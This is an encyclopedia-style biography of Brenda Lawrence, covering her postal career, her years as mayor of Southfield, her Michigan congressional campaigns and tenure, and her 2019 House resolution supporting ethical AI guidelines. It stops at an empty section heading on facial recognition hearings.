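# Brenda Lawrence: from Southfield mayor to Michigan congresswoman

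## Detroit, the Postal Service and Southfield city government

Brenda Lawrence (born 1954) is a retired Democratic politician from Michigan who worked for the United States Postal Service for 30 years. In 2001 she was elected mayor of Southfield, a suburb on Detroit's northern border, becoming the first Black person and the first woman to hold the office. She represented Michigan's 14th district in the US House of Representatives from January 2015 to January 2023. The district joined part of Detroit to suburbs including Southfield and Pontiac until redistricting eliminated it after the 2020 census. In February 2019 she introduced a House resolution supporting guidelines for the ethical development of artificial intelligence.

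A primary is the election in which a party's voters choose its candidate. In a strongly Democratic district such as Lawrence's, the winner of the Democratic primary usually wins the seat. Redistricting is the redrawing of electoral boundaries after the census every ten years. Each numbered Congress lasts two years, and Lawrence served in four, from the 114th (2015–2017) to the 117th (2021–2023). A House committee is a group of members responsible for one area of legislation or oversight; the Appropriations Committee, for example, writes the bills that set yearly federal spending. A caucus is a voluntary group of members who share an interest or identity, and it cannot pass bills.

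### From letter carrier to council president

Lawrence was raised by her grandparents on Detroit's northeast side and graduated from the city's Pershing High School in 1971. According to Vote Smart, she worked for the Postal Service from 1978 to 2008. She began as a letter carrier and ended in human resources. Her website gives her final rank as human resources executive, while the official congressional biography, reprinted in Infinite Women's *Brenda L Lawrence*, lists her only as a "manager".

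In February 2026 the radio host Doug Tribou (2026), in *Michigan Black history*, asked Lawrence why she had gone from the Postal Service into politics. She began with her grandmother, who taught her that she had a responsibility to take care of her community. She then said that a letter carrier sees people daily, comes to know their troubles, and shares in their weddings and bereavements. "You learn their stories," she said. This is a politician's account of her own beginnings, given long afterwards, and there is no way to check how much her mail route influenced her. She also said that she entered politics before her postal career ended, and the dates bear this out, since she was still working at the post office when she ran for the school board.

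Lawrence entered local politics through the parent-teacher association at her children's school. She sat on the Southfield Board of Education from 1992 to 1996 and, according to *Brenda Lawrence*, a profile from Iowa State University's Catt Center, served at different times as its president, vice president and secretary. She won a seat on the city council in 1997 and became council president in 1999.

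The Hatch Act, a federal law that limits postal employees' political activity, lets them run for office only in races where no candidate represents a party, according to USPS's *Running for office?* (2023). Southfield's mayoral race is nonpartisan, as Michigan Public's *A longtime incumbent and a former city council president* (2025) notes, so Lawrence could serve as mayor and keep her postal job, which she did for more than six years.

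She was also a student for part of that time. Her biographies disagree more about when she earned her degree than about anything else in her early life. BlackPast's *Brenda Lawrence (1954- )* dates her bachelor's degree in public administration from Central Michigan University to 1976, two years before she joined the Postal Service. The Office of Congresswoman Brenda Lawrence's *Full Biography* gives no date but mentions the degree before her postal career, which suggests that she earned it first. The official congressional biography dates the degree to 2005, Vote Smart lists her as enrolled from 2000 to 2005, and Ballotpedia's *Brenda Lawrence (Michigan)* states that she earned it while mayor.

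The later date, 2005, is better supported for Lawrence's bachelor's degree. It comes from the congressional biography, which is the official record, and fits the span of years Vote Smart gives, whereas only BlackPast gives 1976. The sources also differ on smaller points. Her website lists a Bachelor of Science and earlier study at the University of Michigan, while the official biography lists a B.A. and earlier study at the University of Detroit Mercy. Vote Smart lists both universities, so she may have attended both. If the 2005 date is correct, Lawrence became council president and then mayor without a bachelor's degree, and finished one at about 50 while serving as mayor and working for the Postal Service.

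### The 2001 election

Lawrence defeated Donald Fracassi, who had been mayor since 1973, by 52.6% to 47.4%. Lovy reported in *Election Aftermath* (*Detroit Jewish News*, 9 November 2001) that every other Southfield incumbent who ran that day won, so voters apparently wanted little change beyond a new mayor.

New census figures had just shown, for the first time, that most Southfield residents were African American. In *Brenda Lawrence has done well for Southfield*, the political analyst Jack Lessenberry (2014) recalled meeting white residents during the campaign who were eager to replace Fracassi with Lawrence. He also met upwardly mobile Black residents who firmly opposed having a Black mayor because they believed that any suburb that elected one soon became poor. Lawrence promised them that this would not happen. Lessenberry was recalling conversations from 13 years earlier and does not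 say how many people he spoke to, so his account cannot show how either group voted as a whole.

Southfield continued to change while Lawrence was mayor. *A tale of two cities* (Michigan Public, 2014) reported that the population fell by close to 10% from about 78,000 in the first decade of the century, and that more than 70% of residents were Black by the end of 2014. Michigan Public (2015) estimated that 20% to 25% of residents were white, many of them Jewish, and described the city as still solidly middle class. The decline that some voters had feared in 2001 did not come, but it is much harder to say how far the mayor was responsible, since the whole region went through a recession and a housing collapse in the same years.

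Lawrence told Tribou about a girl at a school who asked whether she was really the mayor, thought about it, and said, "Then I can be mayor, too." She also said that being first brings closer scrutiny, quicker expectations and louder criticism of mistakes, and that a woman in office hears remarks about her hair and clothes that no one makes about a man's suit. In *Brenda Lawrence Talks Women and Politics* (2014), an interview with the Detroit magazine BLAC, she said that when she took office she was the only woman mayor in Oakland County, the large, mostly suburban county that contains Southfield. By 2014 there were three.

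### Running the city

The Southfield Public Library was the most visible building of her mayoralty. BLAC's *Southfield Mayor Brenda Lawrence Talks L. Brooks, Detroit* (2014) credits her with overseeing its construction and reports that residents called it the "Taj Mahal of learning", sometimes mockingly. She replied that a community could hardly be known for anything better. Vote Smart lists her as the founder of a reading program, Southfield Reads!, and a community health program, the Mayor's Walk, but gives no figures on their results.

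Lawrence's work on the foreclosure crisis is far better documented, because she described it to Congress. On 7 March 2008 she testified before the House oversight committee at a hearing on the mortgage crisis and the pay of executives whose companies had helped to cause it. According to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives (2008), she said that people did not expect mass foreclosure in a city like Southfield, which was middle- and upper-class and in a county that she ranked fifth in the country by median income. Yet the city had 500 vacant homes in foreclosure, about 3% of its single-family houses. During 2007, lenders had begun foreclosure on 8,000 homes in Oakland County and 47,000 in metropolitan Detroit. Some owners who owed more than their houses were worth were walking away from them.

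She then set out what the city did about each empty house:

- Inspectors visited as soon as the city identified it, and boarded it up if necessary.
- They checked the utilities and, if these were not working, shut off the water so that pipes would not freeze and burst.
- Staff took the lender's name from the foreclosure notice, so that the city had someone to hold responsible for upkeep.
- The address went into a database for monthly reinspection, and the police received the list so that they could step up patrols nearby.

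All of this cost money, and the city's revenue was falling. Lower house values reduced property tax, which she called the principal source of revenue for local governments across the country, and Michigan had cut its aid to cities. She worried that foreclosures would shrink the tax base and leave less money for police, libraries and roads. This is the clearest statement of her budget problem in these years, but it doesn't cover what she cut or spared.

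She did not think cities could fix this alone. In November 2007 she and other members of the US Conference of Mayors had met mortgage companies in Detroit and pressed them to modify loans instead of foreclosing. In January 2008 the mayors asked Congress for block grants to help cities look after vacant houses, changes to the Federal Housing Administration so that it could help more owners in trouble, and more money for housing counseling. Anthony Yezer, an economist who testified after her, partly agreed. He wanted more attention to loan modification and noted that many borrowers in difficulty never contacted their lender. But he thought the emphasis on teaching borrowers about finance was misplaced, and he blamed the wave of defaults chiefly on falling house prices, which no city government could reverse.

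Near the end of her mayoralty, Lawrence told Michigan Public that the city had relied on community policing and on fighting blight. She said that officers were in the schools and neighborhoods, that people knew them, and that residents had numbers to call at any hour if they saw something suspicious. Under a program called "Two Kids and a Truck", the city hired college students to drive around cutting grass and repairing broken windows at abandoned properties, and it billed the bank if a bank owned the property. This closely matches what she had told Congress almost seven years before, so it seems well established that the city followed these policies. Their effect is less clear, because neither account includes crime figures or a count of houses brought back into use. Michigan Public, though admiring, also found too many empty storefronts and thousands of square feet of unused office space.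 It reported that population and office occupancy were recovering by late 2014, and that a new complex of shops and offices was being built at Twelve Mile and Southfield Roads.

Southfield's voters re-elected Lawrence in 2005, 2009 and 2013. She ran unopposed in 2005 and 2013, and in 2009 she won 77.6% of the vote against Sylvia Jordan, a former council member. The 2009 result is better evidence of enthusiasm for her than the 9,966 votes she received in 2013, because voters had an alternative in 2009. The City of Southfield's *2013 General Election* (2021) shows that the clerk, Nancy Banks, who was also unopposed, received 9,924 votes.

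### Two defeats outside Southfield

Lawrence was much less successful with a wider electorate. On 9 May 2008, she announced a campaign for Oakland County executive, the head of the county government. Her opponent was L. Brooks Patterson, a Republican who had held the post for 16 years. In the *Detroit Free Press* report *Southfield mayor to run for executive post*, Damron (2008) lists her issues as foreclosures, mass transit, sprawl and regionalism, meaning closer cooperation between Detroit and its suburbs. She expected to need more than $1 million. The county's Democratic chairman called her the strongest candidate the party had ever run for the job. Skeptics pointed to Patterson's fame and his economic record, especially Automation Alley, a cluster of high-tech businesses that had spread beyond the county.

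Patterson beat Lawrence by 58.1% to 41.6% in a year when Barack Obama carried the county easily, according to Wikipedia's *2008 Oakland County Executive election*. Many people must therefore have voted for both Obama and Patterson. Some voters in Southfield, Lawrence's home city, also split their tickets. The City of Southfield's *General Election November 2008* (2021) shows that she won there by more than four to one, with 34,245 votes to Patterson's 7,580. But in another contest on the same ballot, the Republican, David Law, received only 4,502 Southfield votes to 35,909 for the Democrat, Jessica Cooper. Patterson received about 3,000 more votes in the city than Law did, which looks more like a personal following than a verdict on Lawrence as mayor.

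Lawrence retired from the Postal Service in the same year as the campaign, which raises the question of whether she left before becoming a candidate. The county race was partisan, and the Hatch Act bars postal employees from partisan races even while they are on leave. Announcing a candidacy counts as running, so she had to have left the Postal Service by 9 May to comply. The rule also affected other Michigan postal workers around this time. In August 2008, Government Executive's *What Is This Hatch Act You Speak Of?* (2008) reported that three postal workers in Gratiot County had been shocked to learn they were holding local office illegally, one of them after 12 years as a township clerk. In July 2009, the U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which enforces the law, asked for the dismissal of a postal employee who had run for clerk of another Michigan township in 2008, according to its *Office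 of Special Counsel Files Complaint for Disciplinary Action* (2009).

Lawrence could not have run for partisan office while staying at the Postal Service, but she did not necessarily leave in order to run. USPS said in a January 2015 notice that she retired in 2008 after 30 years, but did not give the month or a reason. Thirty years is a natural point at which to retire. The dates fit either explanation: she may have retired on schedule, which freed her to seek partisan office, or she may have timed her retirement so that she could run.

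In August 2010 Virg Bernero, the mayor of Lansing and the Democratic candidate for governor, chose Lawrence as his running mate. They campaigned as two mayors with what they called a "Main Street Agenda", and lost by 58% to 40% to the Republicans Rick Snyder and Brian Calley. This second defeat reveals less about her than the first, because Michigan voters cast one vote for governor and lieutenant governor together, which makes it impossible to separate her appeal from Bernero's. Democrats also lost every other statewide race in Michigan that year. Bernero still supported her in 2014, when he told BLAC that politics was largely a matter of timing and that her time had come.

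She remained mayor after both losses and left the office only when she entered Congress. The congressional biography and Ballotpedia date her departure to 2014, while BlackPast and the Catt Center correctly date it to 2015. Michigan Public reported on 31 December 2014 that she would resign the following week to take her seat, which means she left in early January 2015 after a little over 13 years as mayor. An obituary notice from the City of Southfield (2023) also supports the later date, since it names Donald Fracassi as acting mayor in 2015. Lawrence had beaten him in 2001, and he had been back on the council since 2003.

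## Winning the 14th district and working in the House

### Third place in 2012

In August 2012, Lawrence lost her first run for Congress, her third defeat in a race outside Southfield. Redistricting after the 2010 census had put Southfield in a new 14th district. Ezekiel (2012) reported in *Incumbent Peters wins 14th District Dem primary for U.S. House* that the district zigzagged for 75 miles across southeast Michigan and was only half a mile wide in places.

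Under the new map, two sitting members of Congress also ran against each other. Gary Peters had represented the 9th district, and Hansen Clarke had represented many of the Detroit voters who now lived in the 14th. Peters won the Democratic primary with 47% to Clarke's 35%. Lawrence was the only one of the three who lived in the new district, but she came third with 13%, or 11,644 votes.

Peters soon gave up the seat to run for the Senate. In the 2014 primary Lawrence received 26,387 votes, more than twice her 2012 total, although fewer people voted. That was 36% of the vote, against 32% for Rudy Hobbs, a state representative from Southfield, and 31% for Clarke.

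### How she won in 2014

Hobbs had entered politics knocking on doors for Lawrence, and he called her his "political mom". According to Headapohl (2014), in *Meet The Candidates*, he phoned her in May 2013 before announcing his run for Congress, and she did not say she wanted the seat. By the time she entered the race in January 2014, he was well on his way to becoming the party establishment's choice. He won the support of the Levin family, which included Michigan's retiring senator and a long-serving congressman, as well as the United Auto Workers, the state AFL-CIO, the main teachers' union and the Detroit Regional Chamber of Commerce. Headapohl thought many of these endorsements would have gone to Lawrence if Hobbs had not moved first. Lawrence complained that he had a head start of a year and a half, but it was closer to eight months.

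The candidates differed little on policy. Hobbs told Lessenberry that there was nothing on which they absolutely disagreed. Lawrence campaigned on education, regional mass transit, and protection for women and the elderly. She also wanted a federal minimum wage of $10.10 an hour, guaranteed paid sick leave, and student debt relief, with higher taxes on top earners to pay for it.

Lawrence won the primary after raising $383,649, compared with $607,806 for Hobbs and $173,124 for Clarke. These figures exclude independent spending, which outside groups must not coordinate with a candidate. Influence Explorer's *Michigan House, District 14* lists $232,638 in support of Hobbs from GOALPAC, the political committee of Congressman Sander Levin, Hobbs's former employer. It also lists $166,175 in support of Lawrence from Women Vote!, the spending arm of EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women who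 support abortion rights. Women Vote! spent another $116,667 against Clarke.

Outside groups spent about $50,000 more on Lawrence's side than on Hobbs's. Including this money with what the candidates raised, Hobbs had about $840,000 and Lawrence about $550,000, or $666,000 counting the campaign against Clarke. Lawrence still had less money behind her, but the gap was much narrower than in the candidates' own fundraising.

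Women Vote! directed all of its attacks at Clarke, which made sense at the time. In July, Lessenberry told the *Detroit Jewish News* that the polls were volatile but showed a close race between Clarke and Lawrence, with Hobbs an outside possibility. The itemized spending in ProPublica's *Michigan’s 14th District House Race* begins with mail supporting Lawrence on 11 July. Mail opposing Clarke followed a week later, then a website and online advertising. On 29 July the group bought radio time supporting her and opposing him.

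The table shows where Lawrence beat each opponent. It combines district totals from Ballotpedia with local counts from the City of Southfield's *2014 Primary Election* (2021) and the City of Detroit's *Unofficial Summary Election Totals Report Aug 2014* (2014). The vote in the rest of the district is the total minus the two cities. Because the Detroit count is unofficial, the figures for Detroit and the rest of the district are approximate.

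| Candidate | Southfield | Detroit | Rest of district | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Brenda Lawrence | 5,281 | 11,672 | 9,434 | 26,387 |
| Rudy Hobbs | 4,374 | 8,058 | 11,564 | 23,996 |
| Hansen Clarke | 1,775 | 13,175 | 7,916 | 22,866 |

Lawrence finished 3,521 votes ahead of Clarke across the district, leading him by 3,506 votes in Southfield and by 15 everywhere else combined.

Lawrence owed her win over Hobbs to Detroit, where she finished about 3,600 votes ahead of him. Outside the city he led by about 1,200 votes, even though she carried Southfield, where they both had a political base. Ellis Insight's *MI-14 Flips* (2014) reports that Hobbs was ahead early on the morning after the election, and that Lawrence passed him once many precincts in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, had reported. These results cast doubt on some accounts that she led in Oakland County.

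Clarke, who lived in Detroit and had represented it, won the city by less than he might have hoped. His lead came entirely from absentee ballots, on which he beat Lawrence by 6,462 to 4,848. Among Detroiters who voted on election day, she beat him by 111 votes. Some absentee voters would have returned their ballots before the attacks on Clarke began, so the difference could mean that the attacks worked. It could also mean that absentee voters, who tend to be older, preferred a politician they had known for longer.

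Name recognition is the most likely reason Lawrence won with less money than Hobbs, who described his own lack of it as his largest obstacle. She had been mayor for more than 12 years, and her three losing campaigns, in the county, the state and the district, had introduced her to voters. She also benefited from a divided field, since nearly two-thirds of primary voters chose someone else.

The Republican Party "all but ceded" the November 2014 election by nominating a political unknown, Christina Barr, according to an Associated Press report in CBS News' *Southfield Mayor Lawrence Wins US House Seat*. Lawrence won the general election with 77.8% of the vote in 2014, 78.5% in 2016, 80.9% in 2018 and 79.3% in 2020. She also faced little competition in the Democratic primaries, winning 87.4% of the vote in 2016, running unopposed in 2018 and winning 93.2% in 2020.

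### Committees and party posts

Lawrence sat on the House's oversight committee throughout her eight years and changed her other assignment twice.

| Congress | Committees |
|---|---|
| 114th (2015–2017) | Oversight and Government Reform; Small Business |
| 115th (2017–2019) | Oversight and Government Reform; Transportation and Infrastructure |
| 116th (2019–2021) | Oversight and Reform; Appropriations |
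| 117th (2021–2023) | Oversight and Reform; Appropriations |

The oversight committee investigates federal agencies and handles legislation on the Postal Service, so it suited Lawrence, a former postal employee. The Small Business Committee oversees federal lending and other help for small firms. On Transportation and Infrastructure, she joined the subcommittees on aviation, on highways and transit, and on water resources and the environment, according to the Office of Congresswoman Brenda L. Lawrence's *Biography*. Mass transit had been one of her main issues in 2014, and this post gave her a part in writing transit bills.

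Appropriations was the most powerful of these assignments, and Lawrence joined it as Democrats took control of the House in January 2019. Republicans had held the majority during her first four years, and members of the minority can question witnesses and offer amendments but have little say over which bills advance.

She also held several posts outside the committees. In the 115th Congress she was a senior whip, helping party leaders count and gather votes. She was also secretary of the Congressional Black Caucus and later its second vice chair. She was vice chair of both the Congressional Caucus for Women's Issues and the Democratic Women's Working Group, and she co-chaired the caucuses on foster youth and adoption.

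### Between the party's two wings

Lawrence belonged to both the New Democrat Coalition, a group of centrist, business-friendly Democrats, and the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group on the party's left. She also joined the Medicare for All Caucus, which supports government health insurance for everyone. Her votes are a better guide to her positions than these memberships, since joining a caucus requires little of a member.

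Ballotpedia lists 23 key votes in the 117th Congress, and Lawrence voted yes on every one. Most of these votes do not show whether she was a centrist or a progressive, because nearly all Democrats supported voting rights, abortion rights and the second impeachment of Donald Trump. Her votes on infrastructure and defense are more informative. She voted for the 2021 infrastructure bill, which six Democrats on the party's left, including Rashida Tlaib from neighboring Detroit, opposed because the House had not yet passed a larger package of social spending. She also voted for both annual defense bills on the list, which dozens of Democrats, mostly progressives, opposed.

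Her presidential endorsements fit the same pattern. She endorsed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and Kamala Harris and then Joe Biden in 2020, rather than candidates from the party's left. Her campaign promises on wages and student debt were progressive, but when the party's left and its leadership disagreed in these cases, she sided with the leadership. These are only a few cases, and Democratic leaders controlled which bills reached the floor in those two years, so they could usually avoid votes that would split the party.

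### Following her priorities into law

After winning her 2016 primary, Lawrence said she was working on gun violence, foster care and infrastructure (Tinsley, 2016, *Brenda Lawrence Wins Democratic Primary*). Congress passed laws on all three before she left. In February 2018 it overhauled federal funding for foster care through the Family First Prevention Services Act, part of a larger budget law. Lawrence voted for bills to expand background checks and ban assault weapons, which passed the House 227–203 and 217–213 but never became law. In June 2022 she voted for the narrower Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, which became law. The infrastructure bill became law in November 2021. She was one of more than 200 members who voted for each of the gun and infrastructure bills, so her votes are better evidence of her positions than of her influence.

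She was more visible in the effort to get federal money for Flint, a Michigan city outside her district where lead had contaminated the drinking water. On 27 September 2016 she appeared at the Capitol with Michigan's two senators, Gary Peters and Debbie Stabenow, to call for Flint aid in a government funding bill. Congress left the money out of that bill but approved it in December, as part of a $170 million package for places with contaminated water. Much of Michigan's delegation had pressed for the aid, so her contribution cannot be reliably separated from theirs.

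In 2020 Lawrence turned her attention to the Postal Service, her former employer. It was losing money, and many states expected a large increase in voting by mail because of the pandemic. Democrats proposed $25 billion for the service and a ban on operational changes that would slow the mail. The House passed the bill 257–150 on 22 August, and Lawrence was among the Michigan congresswomen who publicly urged that it become law. The Republican-controlled Senate never took it up.

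### Complaints about her chief of staff

In the fall of 2017 Lawrence introduced a bill to require harassment training for congressional staff. Linderman noted in *Michigan Lawmaker Puts Top Aide On Leave Amid Allegations* that Lawrence had once investigated harassment complaints herself. On 6 November she spoke on a panel about the importance of speaking out against sexual harassment.

Hours later, Politico reported that three women who had worked for Lawrence accused her chief of staff, Dwayne Duron Marshall, of mistreating women in her office. Roll Call's *Lawrence Tells Women to ‘Speak Up’ Amid Reports She Ignored Harassment Complaints* (2017) summarized their accusations: unwanted touching, remarks about women's appearance and questions about their dating lives. All three said they had told Lawrence how he treated them, and two said they had left because of him. Marshall denied the allegations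 and said no one had ever filed a complaint against him.

Lawrence placed Marshall on leave on 7 November. She told CNN (2017) that she was "just learning of these allegations", and she said elsewhere that her staff had never brought her a complaint of sexual harassment. According to Talking Points Memo's *Former Aides Accuse Dem Rep. Of Ignoring Complaints About Top Staffer*, the women acknowledged that they had not used the term "sexual harassment" with her. But they said they had told her that women were uncomfortable around Marshall and that he treated them differently from men, and one said she had described inappropriate comments. Lawrence may have heard this as a complaint about a difficult manager, though a former harassment investigator would have been better placed than most employers to ask further questions.

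Her later denial went further and is much harder to reconcile with the women's account. In a 20 November interview reported by The Hill's *Mich. rep*, she said, "None of those concerns were given to me." She was denying that the women had raised those concerns with her at all, however they worded them. The press coverage does not settle whether they did, because it rests on Politico's interviews with three unnamed women and on the denials of Lawrence and Marshall.

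Marshall had resigned by then. Lawrence announced on 16 November that she had accepted his resignation, and she brought in outside lawyers to assess her office. She also promised staff a "clearly defined communication process" for raising concerns, according to Roll Call's *Lawrence’s Chief of Staff Resigns Over Harassment Allegations* (2017). At the end of the month, the House adopted a separate resolution that required anti-harassment training for members and staff, which achieved the main aim of her bill.

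### The Black-Jewish caucus

Early in 2019 Lawrence introduced her House resolution on ethical artificial intelligence, and that June she helped launch the Congressional Caucus on Black-Jewish Relations. She traced the caucus to a conversation on the House floor with John Lewis, the Georgia congressman and civil rights leader. Lewis held an annual dinner for Black and Jewish members, and she asked him why he had never turned it into a formal caucus. He replied that there had never been one "but there should be", according to her account in The Times of Israel's *Black-Jewish congressional caucus enters murky waters as founder retires*.

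Lawrence recruited Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Jewish Democrat from Florida, and consulted Jewish organizations. They launched the caucus at the annual conference of the American Jewish Committee, an advocacy group. Lewis joined them, along with Republicans Lee Zeldin of New York, who is Jewish, and Will Hurd of Texas, who is Black. The founders wanted members of both parties to agree on what counted as racist or antisemitic and to condemn it together.

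The caucus grew to 64 members by the fall of 2022, but its only Republican, Zeldin, was about to leave Congress. Lawrence said she had replaced departing Democrats but could not find new Republicans. When she asked Republicans to speak out against anti-Black racism, she said, some demanded in response that Democrats condemn Black Lives Matter or the far-left protest movement Antifa, and one Black Republican pointed to his own success. She credited Zeldin with being willing to discuss the issue and challenging her on points she needed to understand, but said he was more willing to condemn antisemitism than anti-Black racism.

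Lawrence also had disagreements within her own party. She said she understood the pain of Tlaib, a Palestinian American whose grandmother lives in the West Bank, but objected to what she regarded as Tlaib's blanket accusations against Israelis, which she compared to Trump's generalizations about Black Americans.

The caucus's public statements were as lopsided as the conversations she described. The Times of Israel found that it had responded in substance only to antisemitism, and only to extreme cases such as the 2022 hostage-taking at a Texas synagogue. It mentioned anti-Black racism mainly when commemorating the civil rights movement or the end of slavery. This is a serious weakness in a group that set out to confront both, and the shortage of Republicans cannot fully explain it, since nearly all the members were Democrats.

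The caucus also had no significant legislation of its own. Lawrence argued that it had been instrumental in passing a measure to expand funding for prosecuting hate crimes, but many other groups supported such measures, and she gave no example of a vote it had changed. She and Wasserman Schultz said its real work was the public forums they had held with members of both communities. Zeldin credited Lawrence with increasing the caucus's membership and influence, and hoped more Republicans would join after he and Lawrence had left.

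## The 2019 resolution on ethical artificial intelligence

On 27 February 2019 Lawrence introduced House Resolution 153, which supported writing guidelines for the ethical development of artificial intelligence. Her main partner was Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district included part of Silicon Valley. Both sat on the House oversight committee and belonged to the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus. The official text, *Supporting the development of guidelines for ethical development of artificial intelligence* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2019), lists seven other Democrats who joined them that day. One was Haley Stevens of Michigan, whom Lawrence endorsed in 2026. The House sent the resolution to its Committee on Science, Space, and Technology.

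H.Res. 153 was a simple resolution, which only one chamber of Congress considers. Adopting it would have put the House on record in favor of guidelines for ethical artificial intelligence. Members could then have cited that position when arguing for a bill, but the resolution would not have created any new legal duties.

### The ten aims

The resolution lists ten aims for the guidelines. The table groups them by subject, with their original numbers in parentheses.

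| Subject | Aims |
|---|---|
| Openness and accountability | Involve industry, government, universities and civil society (1); make AI systems transparent and explainable (2); ensure accountability and oversight for "all automated decisionmaking" (6) |
| Privacy | Protect personal data and the privacy of information (4) |
| Work and education | Give people the chance to find meaningful work and earn a living (5); support lifelong learning in the sciences and humanities (7) |
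| Fairness and inclusion | Help to empower women and marginalized groups (3); make access to technology and its benefits fair (8) |
| Safety | Support research across disciplines on "safe and beneficial" AI (9); ensure the safety, security and "control of AI systems now and in the future" (10) |

The sixth aim is the broadest, since "all automated decisionmaking" would include simple scoring formulas as well as advanced AI. The ninth and tenth concern the danger that people might build systems they cannot reliably control, which is different from lost privacy or unfair treatment. Because the tenth extends to future systems, it covers AI far more capable than anything that existed in 2019. But the text does not define control, which could mean an off switch or something much more demanding.

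The preamble cites the Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence, a statement that the G7, a group of large democracies, issued at its 2018 summit in Canada. The law blog Inside Global Tech describes it as a commitment to "human-centric" AI that promotes economic growth, trust, gender equality and inclusion. Lawrence's list has much in common with the statement, particularly in its aims on women and marginalized groups.

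The resolution names no agency to write the guidelines, sets no deadline and includes no penalty for ignoring them. Inside Global Tech overstated the resolution's effect in writing that it "requires the government" to develop guidelines, because the text only expresses support for them. The blog correctly noted that the resolution lacked the force of law. It still considered the list the most concrete attempt by either chamber up to then to describe ethical AI, which indicates how little Congress had done on the subject by early 2019.

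### Detroit and "the few"

Lawrence's main reason for the resolution was AI's effect on work, Kaye reported in *Lawmakers introduce House resolution on ethical AI*. Lawrence said that Detroit had a workforce participation rate of 53.4%, meaning that only about half of its adults had a job or were looking for one. The city also had one of the lowest rates of internet connection in the country. Representing Detroit had made her realize that advances in technology were "helping the few and not the many".

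Lawrence used the same contrast on the day she introduced the resolution. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, she called for public involvement "so that the few don't make decisions for the many". This statement was about who decides how technology develops, which the resolution addresses through its aim of involving civil society. Her remark about Detroit was about who benefits from technology, which the aims on work, learning and access address. None of the ten aims mentions internet connections, although fair access to technological services could include them.

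Lawrence had raised the effect of AI on jobs eight months earlier. On 13 June 2018 she introduced the Artificial Intelligence Reporting Act, or AIR Act, with Daniel Lipinski of Illinois, who later cosponsored H.Res. 153. It would have required a federal working group on AI to send Congress annual reports, according to Legilist's *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Act of 2018 or the AIR Act of 2018* (2018). Countable's *Should Congress Get Updates About Advancements in Artificial Intelligence?* lists what the reports had to cover:

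- a plan for unclassified research on AI
- how federal agencies were using the technology
- efforts to diversify the federal research workforce

Lawrence said that automation and AI would "cause major disruptions in our labor forces", and that the bill would give Congress data to prepare workers for new jobs. The required contents fit that purpose poorly, because the only item about workers concerned federal research staff, and nothing obliged the working group to estimate how many jobs AI would remove or create elsewhere. Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, supported the bill mainly as a way to keep up with other countries. In his *Statement in Support of the Artificial Intelligence Reporting Act of 2018*, he pointed out that China had overtaken the United States in patent applications for AI in 2015. The AIR Act went to the science committee on the day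 Lawrence introduced it and got no further, according to ProPublica's *H.R.6090* (2018).

The resolution also left out some effects of AI on people who already had jobs. Kaye cited a January 2019 report from the research institute Data & Society, which found that employers often overlook the work their staff do to make new AI systems function. The report called for adequate protection and pay for those workers. Lawrence's fifth aim concerns the chance to find meaningful work, so guidelines based on it might not have covered working conditions.

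Lawrence said AI could help with climate change and inequality. At an event covered in The Hill's *Lawmakers call for expanded AI role in education, business to remain competitive*, she said that American competitiveness depended on "embracing this technology" and that schools should promote it. She also said that developers had built biases into algorithms and that these biases had to be removed.

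### Support from Facebook and IBM

Facebook, IBM and BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, endorsed the resolution. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, also endorsed it and singled out its aim on safety and control. The New Democrat Coalition, to which Lawrence belonged, included the resolution in its *Technology Bill Endorsements*.

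The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy rights group, was friendly but more reserved. EPIC's *Representatives Lawrence and Khana Introduce Resolution on AI Policy* (2019) describes the resolution as a set of core principles, including transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. EPIC noted that it had proposed similar principles, which more than 250 experts had endorsed. It wanted legislation based on them, a step that H.Res. 153 did not take.

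The Intercept's *Should We Trust Artificial Intelligence Regulation by Congress If Facebook Supports It?* sharply criticizes the companies' support. It compares the resolution to a statement in favor of clean air that ExxonMobil and the coal industry had endorsed. It points out that Facebook offered advertisers predictions of users' future behavior, and that IBM had used New York police camera footage to develop software that could search for people by skin tone. The article also criticizes the resolution for not defining "control" and "oversight", since oversight could mean government regulation or merely companies policing themselves.

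Khanna answered that the endorsements were no more than a thumbs-up. He wanted experts from the companies to take part in discussions about regulation, but said the past few years had shown that self-regulation "doesn't work". As an example of oversight, he said the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, should audit an algorithm if it received a complaint of systematic bias and the evidence met a standard of probable cause. He opposed making Facebook submit every algorithm to a regulator because he thought this would "stifle innovation".

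Lawrence told Kaye that the resolution was a "necessary first step". She hoped AI developers would work toward the guidelines, and said that if they did not, she and her colleagues would look into how best to ensure transparency and accountability.

The resolution's text is vague, as The Intercept complained. It would have imposed nothing on Facebook, so the company could endorse accountability for all automated decisions without changing any product. Its endorsement was therefore weak evidence that it planned to act differently. The companies' records are less damaging to the resolution itself, because the Future of Life Institute also supported it and nothing in the text favors the industry over its critics.

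Lawrence's plan for further measures depended on knowing whether developers were falling short, but the resolution gave her no way to find out. It assigned nobody to write the guidelines or check compliance, and most of its aims are too general to judge whether a company has met them. Khanna's proposed audits would have helped, but the resolution does not include them. Congress also did not need to adopt a simple resolution before regulating AI. Lawrence's own AIR Act was much narrower but would have created a legal duty.

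### No vote in the House

The House took no recorded action on H.Res. 153 after sending it to committee, and the resolution expired with the 116th Congress in January 2021. A 2019 headline on the trade news site AIwire, *House Resolves to Guide AI Ethics*, wrongly suggests that the House adopted it.

The resolution ended with ten cosponsors, all Democrats. The official text names only the eight who signed on at the start, because G. K. Butterfield of North Carolina and Ed Case of Hawaii joined later. ProPublica's *H.RES.153* (2019) gives the total as ten, while LegiScan's *US HR153* (2019) lists 11 sponsors because it includes Lawrence.

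The resolution stalled even though Democrats controlled the House throughout that Congress. Its form did not by itself rule out adoption, since on 8 December 2020 the House adopted another simple resolution on AI, which set out principles for a national strategy (U.S. House of Representatives, *116 HRES 1250 EH*, 2020). The committee did not publicly explain why it took no action on Lawrence's text, and there is no record that she reintroduced it in the 117th Congress.

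### The facial recognition hearings

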